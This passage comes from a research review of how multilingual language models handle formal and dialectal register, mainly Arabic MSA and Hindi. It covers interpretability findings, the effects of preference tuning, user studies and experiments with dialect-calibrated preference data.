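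Normalized mutual information measures how closely automatically sorted clusters of tokens match the true varieties, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM, much lower than for distinct languages, so the varieties overlap heavily. A classifier could still identify the variety of a single token correctly 14% to 25% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 3.8% for guessing. Neighbouring cities, such as Rabat and Fes, were the hardest to tell apart.

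Heavy overlap does not show that MSA is at the centre, so the researchers also measured dominance. For every token, the method estimates the probability that it belongs to each variety's cluster:

dominance of MSA = average probability of belonging to the MSA cluster, over tokens from the 25 dialects

If no variety dominated, each would score about 1 ÷ 26, or 0.038. A score of 0.30 for MSA would mean that dialect tokens gave it 30% of their probability on average. In BLOOM and mGPT, all 26 varieties scored close to 0.038 at every layer, and no variety strongly dominated in the other three models either. MSA therefore does not seem to be an internal hub, even though Robinson and colleagues found that models often answer dialect prompts in MSA.

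### How reliable is the negative result?

The dominance measure can discard the information that identifies a language, because it keeps only the directions in which the representations vary most, to simplify the calculation. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that at some layers of Qwen3 and the larger BLOOM models, this leaves just two dimensions out of thousands. At those layers, a classifier identified the language with 96% to 99% accuracy from the dimensions the measure discarded, but did no better than chance with the two it kept.

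The MSA study largely avoided this collapse by keeping at least 200 dimensions for BLOOM and mGPT and at least 100 for the other models. It still found no dominant variety with other minimums, but the varieties separated better with more dimensions, so the amount of overlap depends partly on this setting.

A different kind of probe might also give a different answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared probes that use the position of a representation, as the MSA study did, with probes that convert it into words before the model has finished processing. The word-based probes found more English in the same representations. A similar test in Arabic could check whether the MSA word for "now", *al-āna*, is available in the middle layers before the Cairene *dilwaʾti* when a model processes a Cairo sentence. The MSA study did not include such a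 test, so it cannot rule out a hub of this kind.

The study also examined models reading short travel phrases, but the choice between MSA and dialect happens when a model writes. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* provides some evidence about the writing stage, from two Arabic assistants, ALLaM and Fanar. The researchers looked for neurons (single units in the network) that were active mainly for one or a few varieties. In ALLaM, 69.5% of these neurons were in three layers near the end of the model. The sets for different dialects overlapped much more with one another than with the MSA set.

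The researchers then shifted the models' replies towards dialect. They calculated the average difference between the representations of matching dialect and MSA sentences, and added it to the model's representations as it replied. Human ratings of MSA formality in Fanar's Egyptian replies fell from 4.95 to 2.39 out of 5. ALLaM stayed in dialect after the difference was added for only the first 10 to 20 tokens, while Fanar needed it for longer. Weakening the MSA neurons had no consistent benefit. These results are consistent with a model that can write both varieties and selects one late in its processing, but they do not show why it usually selects MSA.

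### Overlap without a hub

In *When Alignment Hurts*, Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025) concluded that MSA's presence in a model's representations makes its dialect writing worse, which seems to conflict with the October study. "Alignment" in their title means overlap between the representations of MSA and the dialects, not preference tuning.

They trained the base version of Gemma 3 1B to rewrite MADAR sentences from MSA into each of the 25 dialects and back. In one version, they added a penalty whenever the model's representations extended into the directions that best distinguished MSA from the dialects. They recalculated these directions regularly because training kept changing them. They scored the results with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a text matches a reference translation, based mainly on comparing short runs of characters.

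| Task (Elshabrawy and colleagues) | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 25 dialects | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| Cairo | 16.9 | 21.8 |
| Doha | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| Tunis | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Algiers | 23.6 | 21.7 |
| English into MSA | 18.4 | 15.8 |

Most dialects improved, while Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) got worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the overlap directly. But all the scores are low, the model is small, and the only comparison was with ordinary training. Penalising an unrelated set of directions would have shown whether the benefit came from moving away from MSA.

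The two studies are compatible because a model can represent varieties similarly without using one of them as a hub. Suppose a model represents "now" in nearly the same way in all 26 varieties. MSA then has no special position, and its dominance score is ordinary. But when the model has to write the word in Cairo Arabic, the representation does little to favour *dilwaʾti* over *al-āna*, so the model may write *al-āna* because it is more common in writing. Moving the representation away from MSA would help, even though the model never used MSA as an intermediate language. Elshabrawy and colleagues' task probably made this problem worse, since it gave the model an MSA sentence from which it could copy words.

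Some overlap between the representations of MSA and the dialects is also useful. Across four models, Elshabrawy and colleagues found that dialect writing tended to be better when these representations pointed in similar directions in the early and middle layers, perhaps because the model could then apply what it had learned from MSA. In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis found that Arabic models can transfer what they learn from MSA to dialects, but that some dialects benefit much more than others.

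If this account is right, the default to MSA could come from the frequency of MSA words and from anything in post-training that makes them more likely. Preference tuning could then strengthen the default without reorganizing how the model represents Arabic.

### Features for informality in several languages

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied informality in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the assistant version of a Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each hidden representation into a few features from a list of 131,072. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

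To find features for informality, researchers collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word was sometimes slang and sometimes literal. "Fire", for example, could describe a good film or a burning building. For each language, they ranked features by how much more often each was active for slang than for literal uses, and listed the top 100. In one of the model's deeper layers, ten features were on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than seven, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. But most of the features, 210 in total, were on only one language's list.

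Kialy and colleagues then combined the ten features into a single direction and pushed the model along it, towards either formal or informal language, while it completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. Six of these languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) had not been used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the results from 0 to 1. The average rating for these six languages fell from 0.548 with the strongest formal push to 0.245 with the strongest informal one. The correlation between the push and formality was −0.51 in Japanese and −0.43 in Hindi, close to the −0.51 in English. Sets of random features had almost no effect in English or German, the only two languages in which the researchers tested them.

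About 10% of the completions switched out of the target language, nearly always into English, and this happened more often when the model was pushed towards informal language. The switching could exaggerate the effect in some languages, because the correlations included these completions and casual English would count as informal. This matters little for Japanese, where more than 95% of completions stayed in the language. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features may partly depend on English. Even a feature that responded to slang in Hebrew and Russian but not in English was most strongly associated with English words such as "stuff" and "crazy".

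The formality ratings are also uncertain. Their correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.80 in German to 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked the Hindi or Japanese ratings against human ones. Slang is only part of register. A Japanese completion could have become less formal by using plain verb endings while its share of kango stayed the same, and a Hindi one could have gained slang without losing any tatsamas. Arabic was not among the nine languages.

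### From English preferences to other languages

If a model uses the same features for casual language in English and other languages, a preference learned from English replies could affect the other languages too. Suppose raters regularly choose the less casual of two English replies. Training could make casual replies less likely by making the shared features less active or by weakening their effect on word choice. Since the model would use the same features to write Hindi, its Hindi would also become less casual, even if nobody had compared Hindi replies.

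This remains an inference, because training could instead make English replies less casual through the many features that respond only to English slang, without changing Hindi replies. Kialy and colleagues showed that the shared features can change a model's output, but not that preference tuning acts on them. Dang and colleagues found that English preference data changed answers in other languages, but they did not measure register.

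*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that smaller models, including a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, work mostly in a shared space close to English, while larger ones rely more on separate spaces for each language. A preference might therefore spread between languages less easily in today's largest models than the Gemma results suggest. A shared space can also form in models that aren't trained mainly on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese developed one in its middle layers.

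None of the experiments on register compared the same model before and after preference tuning:

| Study | Models | Preference-tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* | BLOOM, mGPT, Qwen2.5-7B, ArabianGPT | No |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes |
| Elshabrawy and colleagues, training experiment | Gemma 3 1B, base version | No |
| *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* | ALLaM-7B-Instruct, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct | Both instruction-tuned; Fanar's training included DPO |
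| Kialy and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Yes |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no MSA hub, which suggests that preference tuning does not necessarily create one, though the evidence comes from a single model and 100 sentences per variety. We don't know whether Gemma's shared features for informality existed before tuning. Holmström and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly increased the general overlap between languages in the smallest BLOOM model but changed it only modestly in larger models. The informality features could therefore already exist in a base model of Gemma's size, but that study did not examine register.

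Researchers could use an open model such as OLMo to test directly whether preference tuning in English makes Hindi answers more formal by suppressing the model's features for informality. They would identify these features after supervised fine-tuning, preference-tune the model on English pairs alone, and measure how active the features were when it answered Hindi questions. If the features became less active and the Hindi became more formal, restoring their earlier activity should make the Hindi casual again. If it did not, the change must have had another cause.

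## Effects on users and the fairness of alignment data

A model that answers in a high register could be harder to understand for people with little schooling. No study appears to have tested whether Arabic or Hindi speakers understand a chatbot answer better in everyday language than in a formal version. The closest evidence concerns children's reading and printed health leaflets. Chatbot trials suggest that many people write to them in everyday or mixed language, but what language they want in reply is less clear. Preference data is a poor guide to what they want, because it contains little dialect and the raters may not speak the varieties they judge.

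### Who can read the high register

In Arab countries, understanding MSA depends heavily on schooling. Gregory, Taha Thomure and Taibah (2021), in *Advancing Arabic Language Teaching and Learning*, a World Bank report, explain that schools expect children to read and write in MSA from the start. Across the Middle East and North Africa, 59% of 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a text suitable for their age.

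Most of this problem is probably not specific to Arabic. The share is 63% in the region's low- and middle-income countries, compared with 53% in low- and middle-income countries worldwide. Gregory and colleagues also blame weak teaching methods, poor materials and the fact that few parents read to their children. Switching to written dialect would not help every weak reader, since Arab schools teach reading through MSA and someone who cannot read MSA may not be able to read dialect either. Spoken replies would help these people more. Written dialect would mainly help people who can read but find MSA difficult, and the reading statistics do not show how many such people there are.

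The Hindi evidence comes from a small study of children's dental leaflets. In *Views of Indian Migrants on Adaptation of Child Oral Health Leaflets*, Arora, Maharaj and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 Hindi-speaking mothers in disadvantaged areas of Sydney, 15 of whom had a college or university education. The translators had tried to use common Hindi terms, but three mothers could not read the Hindi version. Among the other 16, thirteen found it harder to read than English, and only six found it useful to have the information in Hindi.

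Register caused some of the difficulty. One mother asked for the words she uses in everyday life, "not the Hindi I find in my government translations", and another pointed out that people in India say "fruit" too. But many of the mothers were out of practice at reading any Hindi, because they had studied and worked in English. Many thought the leaflets would suit their own parents better. The study cannot separate the two causes. It suggests, though, that a text can seem too formal to readers even when its translators tried to write plainly, so a few annotators may not be enough to establish that a model's Hindi sounds ordinary.

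### What people write to chatbots

The most detailed field trial took place in Lahore, where researchers built a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health for young women at public colleges. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports that the 30 women in its preparatory workshops spoke mainly Urdu, but in messages they all typed it in Latin letters, often mixing in English words. In the two-week trial, 13 women exchanged 403 messages with the chatbot. Five wrote in romanized Urdu, five mixed Urdu and English, and three used only English.

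The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to avoid medical jargon and use simple language familiar to young Pakistani women. It still introduced terms such as "menopause" and "hysterectomy" when relevant. Participants generally found the answers useful and trustworthy, but nobody received a more formal version, so we cannot tell how much the plain language contributed.

Indian professionals also mix languages. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) examined 238 prompts from 40 people, all in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The sample consisted of English-speaking city dwellers, so it provides little evidence about people who speak only Hindi.

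People may not use their preferred variety with a chatbot. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba chat with a bot for five minutes about university and five minutes about local food and culture. Many people there speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. English dominated both conversations, although nearly 79% of people in Curaçao mainly speak Papiamentu at home. The Creole and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of messages about food and culture.

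Topic therefore seems to affect people's choice of language, but their expectations of the machine might too. Bush and colleagues describe an earlier study in which users avoided languages they did not expect a conversational agent to handle. If Egyptians similarly write to chatbots in MSA or English because writing in dialect has failed before, chat logs will contain less dialect than people would like to use.

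### What people want in reply

The best evidence on Hindi is a 2020 experiment by Bawa and colleagues, in which a person secretly helped operate a Hindi-English chatbot. According to *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023), bilingual users preferred a bot that mixed the two languages, especially one that copied their own way of mixing. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) adds that users rated mixing bots significantly higher for naturalness and conversational ability. This suggests that replacing every English word with a tatsama would displease these users, although the experiment did not test tatsamas.

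In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people worked on a map task with a bot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed predictable mixing, but when the bot mixed at random or ungrammatically, they enjoyed the task less and were less successful at it. This drop in success is one of the few measured effects of a chatbot's language on what users achieve, and it came from poor mixing, not excessive formality.

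Other groups are less interested in hearing their own variety from a machine. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German. Respondents favoured tools that understand dialect, especially spoken dialect, over tools that produce it. But the survey's examples of tools that produce dialect were machine translation and spellcheckers, which people use for different purposes from chatbots.

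*Finding A Voice* (2025) found that text chatbots using African American English did no better than ones using standard English, even among speakers of the dialect. When the bots spoke, participants preferred an African American voice. The participants judged other people's conversations with the bots, so they might have reacted differently in conversations of their own.

Little is known about which varieties Arabic speakers want to use with technology. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) calls for research on this, and suggests that one person might want Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), dialect, and English or French in different contexts. Of the ten educational chatbots in *Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025), almost all used MSA and only one used a Saudi dialect. Most of the evaluations measured user satisfaction, but satisfaction with an MSA chatbot does not show whether users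 would have preferred dialect.

A rule that the model should always copy the user's way of writing might not suit everybody. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) asked people which script they would use to answer messages in Arabic script and in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. Algerian and Lebanese participants tended to match the other person's script, while Egyptians leaned towards Arabic script whichever one the message used. The survey concerned messages between people, and script is not the same as register, but the results show that people in different countries differ in how much they match each other's writing.

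### The case for a formal default

An assistant that writes Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) can serve educated readers from Morocco to Iraq without guessing where they come from. Guessing is risky, because even when Al Kautsar and colleagues named the dialect, a language identifier recognized only about half of the best model's replies as that dialect. Defaulting to Cairo Arabic would favour one city's speech over everyone else's. MSA's standard spelling also makes text easier to search and translate. Children may benefit from practice in MSA, since Gregory and colleagues recommend early exposure to it.

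A formal default also reduces the risk of caricature. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including American, British, Indian, Jamaican and African American English, and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style and tone, its replies to speakers of the less prestigious varieties contained more stereotypes and showed less understanding than its default replies. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer and friendlier and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but their stereotyping was 18% worse.

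However, the default replies had these problems too. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 removed nearly all the dialect features from its default replies to several varieties, keeping only 3% of those in African American and Singaporean English. Yet raters of the eight less prestigious varieties judged the default replies 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than raters of standard American and British English did.

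These percentages are hard to interpret precisely, because the messages came from different sources, such as letters, tweets and Reddit posts, and may have differed in topic and tone. The models are also several generations old, and the result may not apply equally to every Arabic dialect. Cairo Arabic is prestigious in Egypt, so a model that replies in it is less likely to seem mocking than one that imitates Sa'idi Arabic.

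### The case against it

A formal default gives the most help to people with the most schooling. It can also sound unnatural. An Egyptian who asks what to cook for dinner would not expect a friend to answer in the language of a news bulletin, even if both understood it.

The argument from neutrality is weaker for Hindi than for Arabic, because a heavily Sanskritized reply can seem to take a side in the religious and political dispute over Persian words. Everyday Hindi is not completely neutral either, but most Hindi speakers already share it. Formal speech can also carry associations with caste. Himal's *How caste pervades Southasian languages* describes a widespread belief in the region that speech partly reveals a person's caste, and points to research on caste differences in Hindi dialects. In classical Sanskrit plays, high-status characters spoke Sanskrit while lower-status characters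 spoke vernacular dialects. It is reasonable to worry that a chatbot's use of Sanskrit loanwords makes lower-caste users feel excluded, though no experiment has shown this.

Another possible harm is that people change their language to suit the machine. Leki Choden, a technology practitioner from Bhutan, warns in BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models* that a language with many local forms could end up with one "official" digital version, and that younger speakers might adjust to it. Short-term adjustment is plausible, given the users who avoided languages they thought an agent could not handle. No one has measured whether Arabic or Hindi speakers carry such habits into conversation at home.

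Health researchers make a similar case for dialect. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in mental health care in the Middle East and North Africa, notes that most language systems learn mainly from MSA and are less accurate with the dialects patients speak. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) cites two earlier Arabic agents as examples of why dialect matters for access and engagement. The measured loss of accuracy concerns how well systems understand patients, so it does not show that patients do worse when a system understands them and replies in MSA.

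A formal default is easiest to justify when the model has no evidence of the user's variety or when the task is formal, and hardest to justify when the user has asked for dialect. In the conversation that Robinson and colleagues published, GPT-4o kept returning to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) after repeated requests for Egyptian Arabic, and neutrality between regions doesn't justify that. Gregory and colleagues point out that MSA and the dialects share much of their vocabulary, and recommend that schools build on it. As a compromise, a chatbot could write simple MSA that relies on these shared words, which would remain readable across regions and require less schooling.

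### Who writes and rates the data

Much of the post-training data in languages other than English started out in English. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction datasets for smaller languages are usually machine translations from English. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about India. It adds, without giving percentages, that the English datasets come mostly from urban contexts and that the users whose feedback tunes the models are unrepresentative. If this is right, a village Hindi speaker has little influence on the text that models learn to imitate or on the feedback used to tune them.

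It is often unclear who produced a dataset. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a review of public Arabic post-training datasets, found that documentation was often inconsistent or missing. The annotators that projects do describe tend to be highly educated. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lists 18 translating, reviewing and validating roles for MSA and five dialects, all filled by people with degrees and ten by people with PhDs. That dataset is test data rather than preference data, but preference projects could easily recruit from the same groups. Kou and colleagues also had native speakers with PhD-level education write their dialect requests.

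Educated annotators, even those who speak a dialect very well, have had the most practice in the high register and may accept a bookish phrase that would puzzle somebody who left school at 12. An annotation project could check for this by asking people with different amounts of schooling to rate the same replies.

Some developers include dialect data, but mainly for translation. The instruction data for *Jais 2* includes translations between English and Egyptian, Levantine and other dialects. One source has 2,000 sentences that native speakers translated into five dialects. Such data can teach a model to translate into Egyptian Arabic on request, but it does not directly teach the model to answer an Egyptian's question in that dialect.

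A dataset can also represent national differences without including differences in speech. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* reports that preferred answers about alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to comparatively liberal norms in Lebanon. A model could learn these differences and still explain the Lebanese view in MSA to a user who wrote in Lebanese Arabic.

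The clearest figures on how rare dialect is in preference data come from English. Kou and colleagues ran automatic detectors on two preference datasets and found dialect features in 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3. The true shares may be lower, because the detectors tend to find too many features in users' requests. With so few examples, a model must learn how to reply to dialect users largely from comparisons of replies to other people.

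### How sincere raters can vote a dialect away

More raters would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a developer hires equal numbers of people from five Arab regions and assigns comparisons at random. Every rater likes their own dialect best, MSA second and the other four dialects least. When raters compare MSA with Egyptian Arabic, the Egyptians choose Egyptian and everybody else chooses MSA, which wins 80% to 20%. MSA beats the other four dialects by the same margin, although it is nobody's first choice.

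Preference tuning can then turn this majority preference into a nearly uniform one. If raters favour MSA by 4 to 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the formula for the optimum implies that a model that began at even odds would favour MSA by 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, and write dialect about 6% of the time.

A chatbot writes a separate reply to each person, so it does not need to compromise on MSA, as a developer printing one leaflet for all five regions sensibly might. If only Egyptians judged replies to requests in Egyptian Arabic, they would choose the Egyptian reply every time in this example. A reward model takes the request as input along with the reply, so it could learn to prefer a different variety for each group if the data contained enough requests from each.

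Two problems would remain even if raters were matched to users. A short question in Hindi may not show whether the user would rather read *kitāb* or *pustak*, and an average over Hindi-speaking raters would favour whichever word the majority preferred. Ordinary comparisons also do not record how much a choice matters to each rater. If 60 raters find formal Hindi slightly more elegant and 40 cannot follow it, formal Hindi still wins by 60 to 40. A setting that lets users choose the register would help with both problems. Kou and colleagues note that Black American participants in earlier research also wanted a choice.

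### Adding dialect to the preference data

Developers can change a model's register without retraining it. Robinson and colleagues did this in Arabic by putting example exchanges in the prompt, and the researchers in Lahore used instructions plus a small classifier that labelled each message as English or Urdu. But somebody has to set these methods up for each product, whereas changing the preference data could change the model's default register.

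Kou and colleagues tested the simplest version of this on OLMo-2-1B. They repeated its DPO stage with extra pairs in which the rejected reply was in standard English and the chosen one was the same reply in African American English or Singlish. They measured how closely the model matched its users on dialect features that were absent from the extra pairs. It matched them no more closely than before with 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 added pairs, even though 20,000 pairs made up 14% of the data.

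Only the largest addition, 60,000 pairs or 33% of the data, worked. Across four training runs, convergence was 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 higher than in control models given the same number of extra pairs in standard English. Even the best run therefore moved replies less than a tenth of the way towards the user. The model followed instructions about as well as the controls.

The added pairs also caused new problems, because they taught the model to favour dialect but not when to use it or how much. The model began using dialect with people who had written in standard English, inserting between 0.10 and 1.06 of the trained features per 100 words. Its replies to Singlish users contained 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of these features as the users' own messages, while its replies to users of African American English contained less than half as many.

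### Calibrated accommodation pairs

Kou and colleagues therefore designed calibrated accommodation pairs, which penalize three errors. Under-accommodation is answering a dialect user in standard English, over-accommodation is using far more dialect than the user does, and imposition is using dialect with a user who wrote in standard English.

The method rewrites the model's own standard reply in two ways. One version uses dialect features about as often as the user does, and the other uses them in every sentence. In half of the preference pairs, the user writes in dialect and the matching version is preferred to the standard reply. In another quarter, the user also writes in dialect and the matching version is preferred to the exaggerated one. In the remaining quarter, the user writes standard English and the standard reply is preferred to the exaggerated one. These pairs made up a third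 of the DPO data.

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-1B. The density columns compare how often the trained features appeared in replies and in users' messages, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training data (Kou and colleagues) | Convergence on untrained features | Density, Singlish | Density, African American English | Dialect features per 100 words for standard-English users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
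| Extra standard pairs (control) | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| One-sided dialect pairs | 0.045 | 2.59 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Calibrated pairs | 0.176 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The calibrated pairs raised convergence without imposing dialect on users of standard English. Convergence also rose by 0.150 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the added pairs. This is encouraging for languages with many dialects, because developers might not need to write pairs for each dialect.

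However, the calibrated pairs' large advantage in convergence over the one-sided pairs is misleading, because Kou and colleagues had built the two sets in different ways. When they rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the newer method, training on them raised convergence by 0.201, slightly more than training on the calibrated pairs did. The real benefit of calibration was that it kept the model from overusing Singlish, which the model trained on the rebuilt one-sided pairs used at more than ten times the user's density.

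The calibrated model also failed three of the five tests that Kou and colleagues set in advance. It did not match users' density of dialect features well enough, partly because it still used far too little African American English. When they varied the amount of Singlish in a request, the amount in the reply changed only about a fifth as much. When a user asked for standard English, the model still used 0.68 dialect features per 100 words. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.017, compared with 0.154 for one-sided pairs.

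The comparison between replies seems essential. Supervised fine-tuning on the matching replies alone did not raise convergence, though Kou and colleagues tried this only once. Adding good dialect replies to the fine-tuning data may therefore not be enough, at least for a small model.

Kou and colleagues tested both kinds of pairs only in English. An Arabic version would require rewriting a reply at several levels of dialectness without changing its content, which may be difficult because MSA and the dialects differ in so much of their grammar. Hindi might be easier, since a program could replace some tatsamas with everyday synonyms and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. In both languages, native speakers would have to check that the intermediate versions sounded natural.

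### Keeping a smaller language fluent

Samuel and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, tried a different approach on Bokmål, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. They wanted to avoid the unnatural phrasing that models pick up from translated replies. They started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text and taught it the chat format with 1,000 English conversations. The model then wrote eight answers to each of a series of prompts translated into Norwegian. A second language model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model never trained on a translated reply.

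Five native speakers compared the fluency of a model trained with the new method with that of the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on machine-translated replies. They preferred the model trained with the new method in 67.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The two models tied about a third of the time, so both wrote mostly fluent Norwegian.

The judge did not need to write good Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges with fluency scores from 39% to 84%, and the models trained with them all scored between 92% and 94%, probably because each model learned only from its own answers, which were already fluent. Starting with translations of the 1,000 conversations lowered the final score from 94.2% to 91.0%.

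A model can be fluent without using an everyday register, though, as a news bulletin in perfect MSA shows. A method that preserves what a model learned in pretraining would also preserve a lean towards MSA, such as the one BLOOM had before tuning. The finding that a poor writer can be a good judge may not extend to a judge that prefers formal language. If some of the eight answers to an Egyptian request were in dialect and others in MSA, such a judge could reward the MSA ones every time, and the model would become more formal while staying fluent. A developer could tell the judge to reward the user's own register instead, but would first have to check with speakers that the judge can recognize it.
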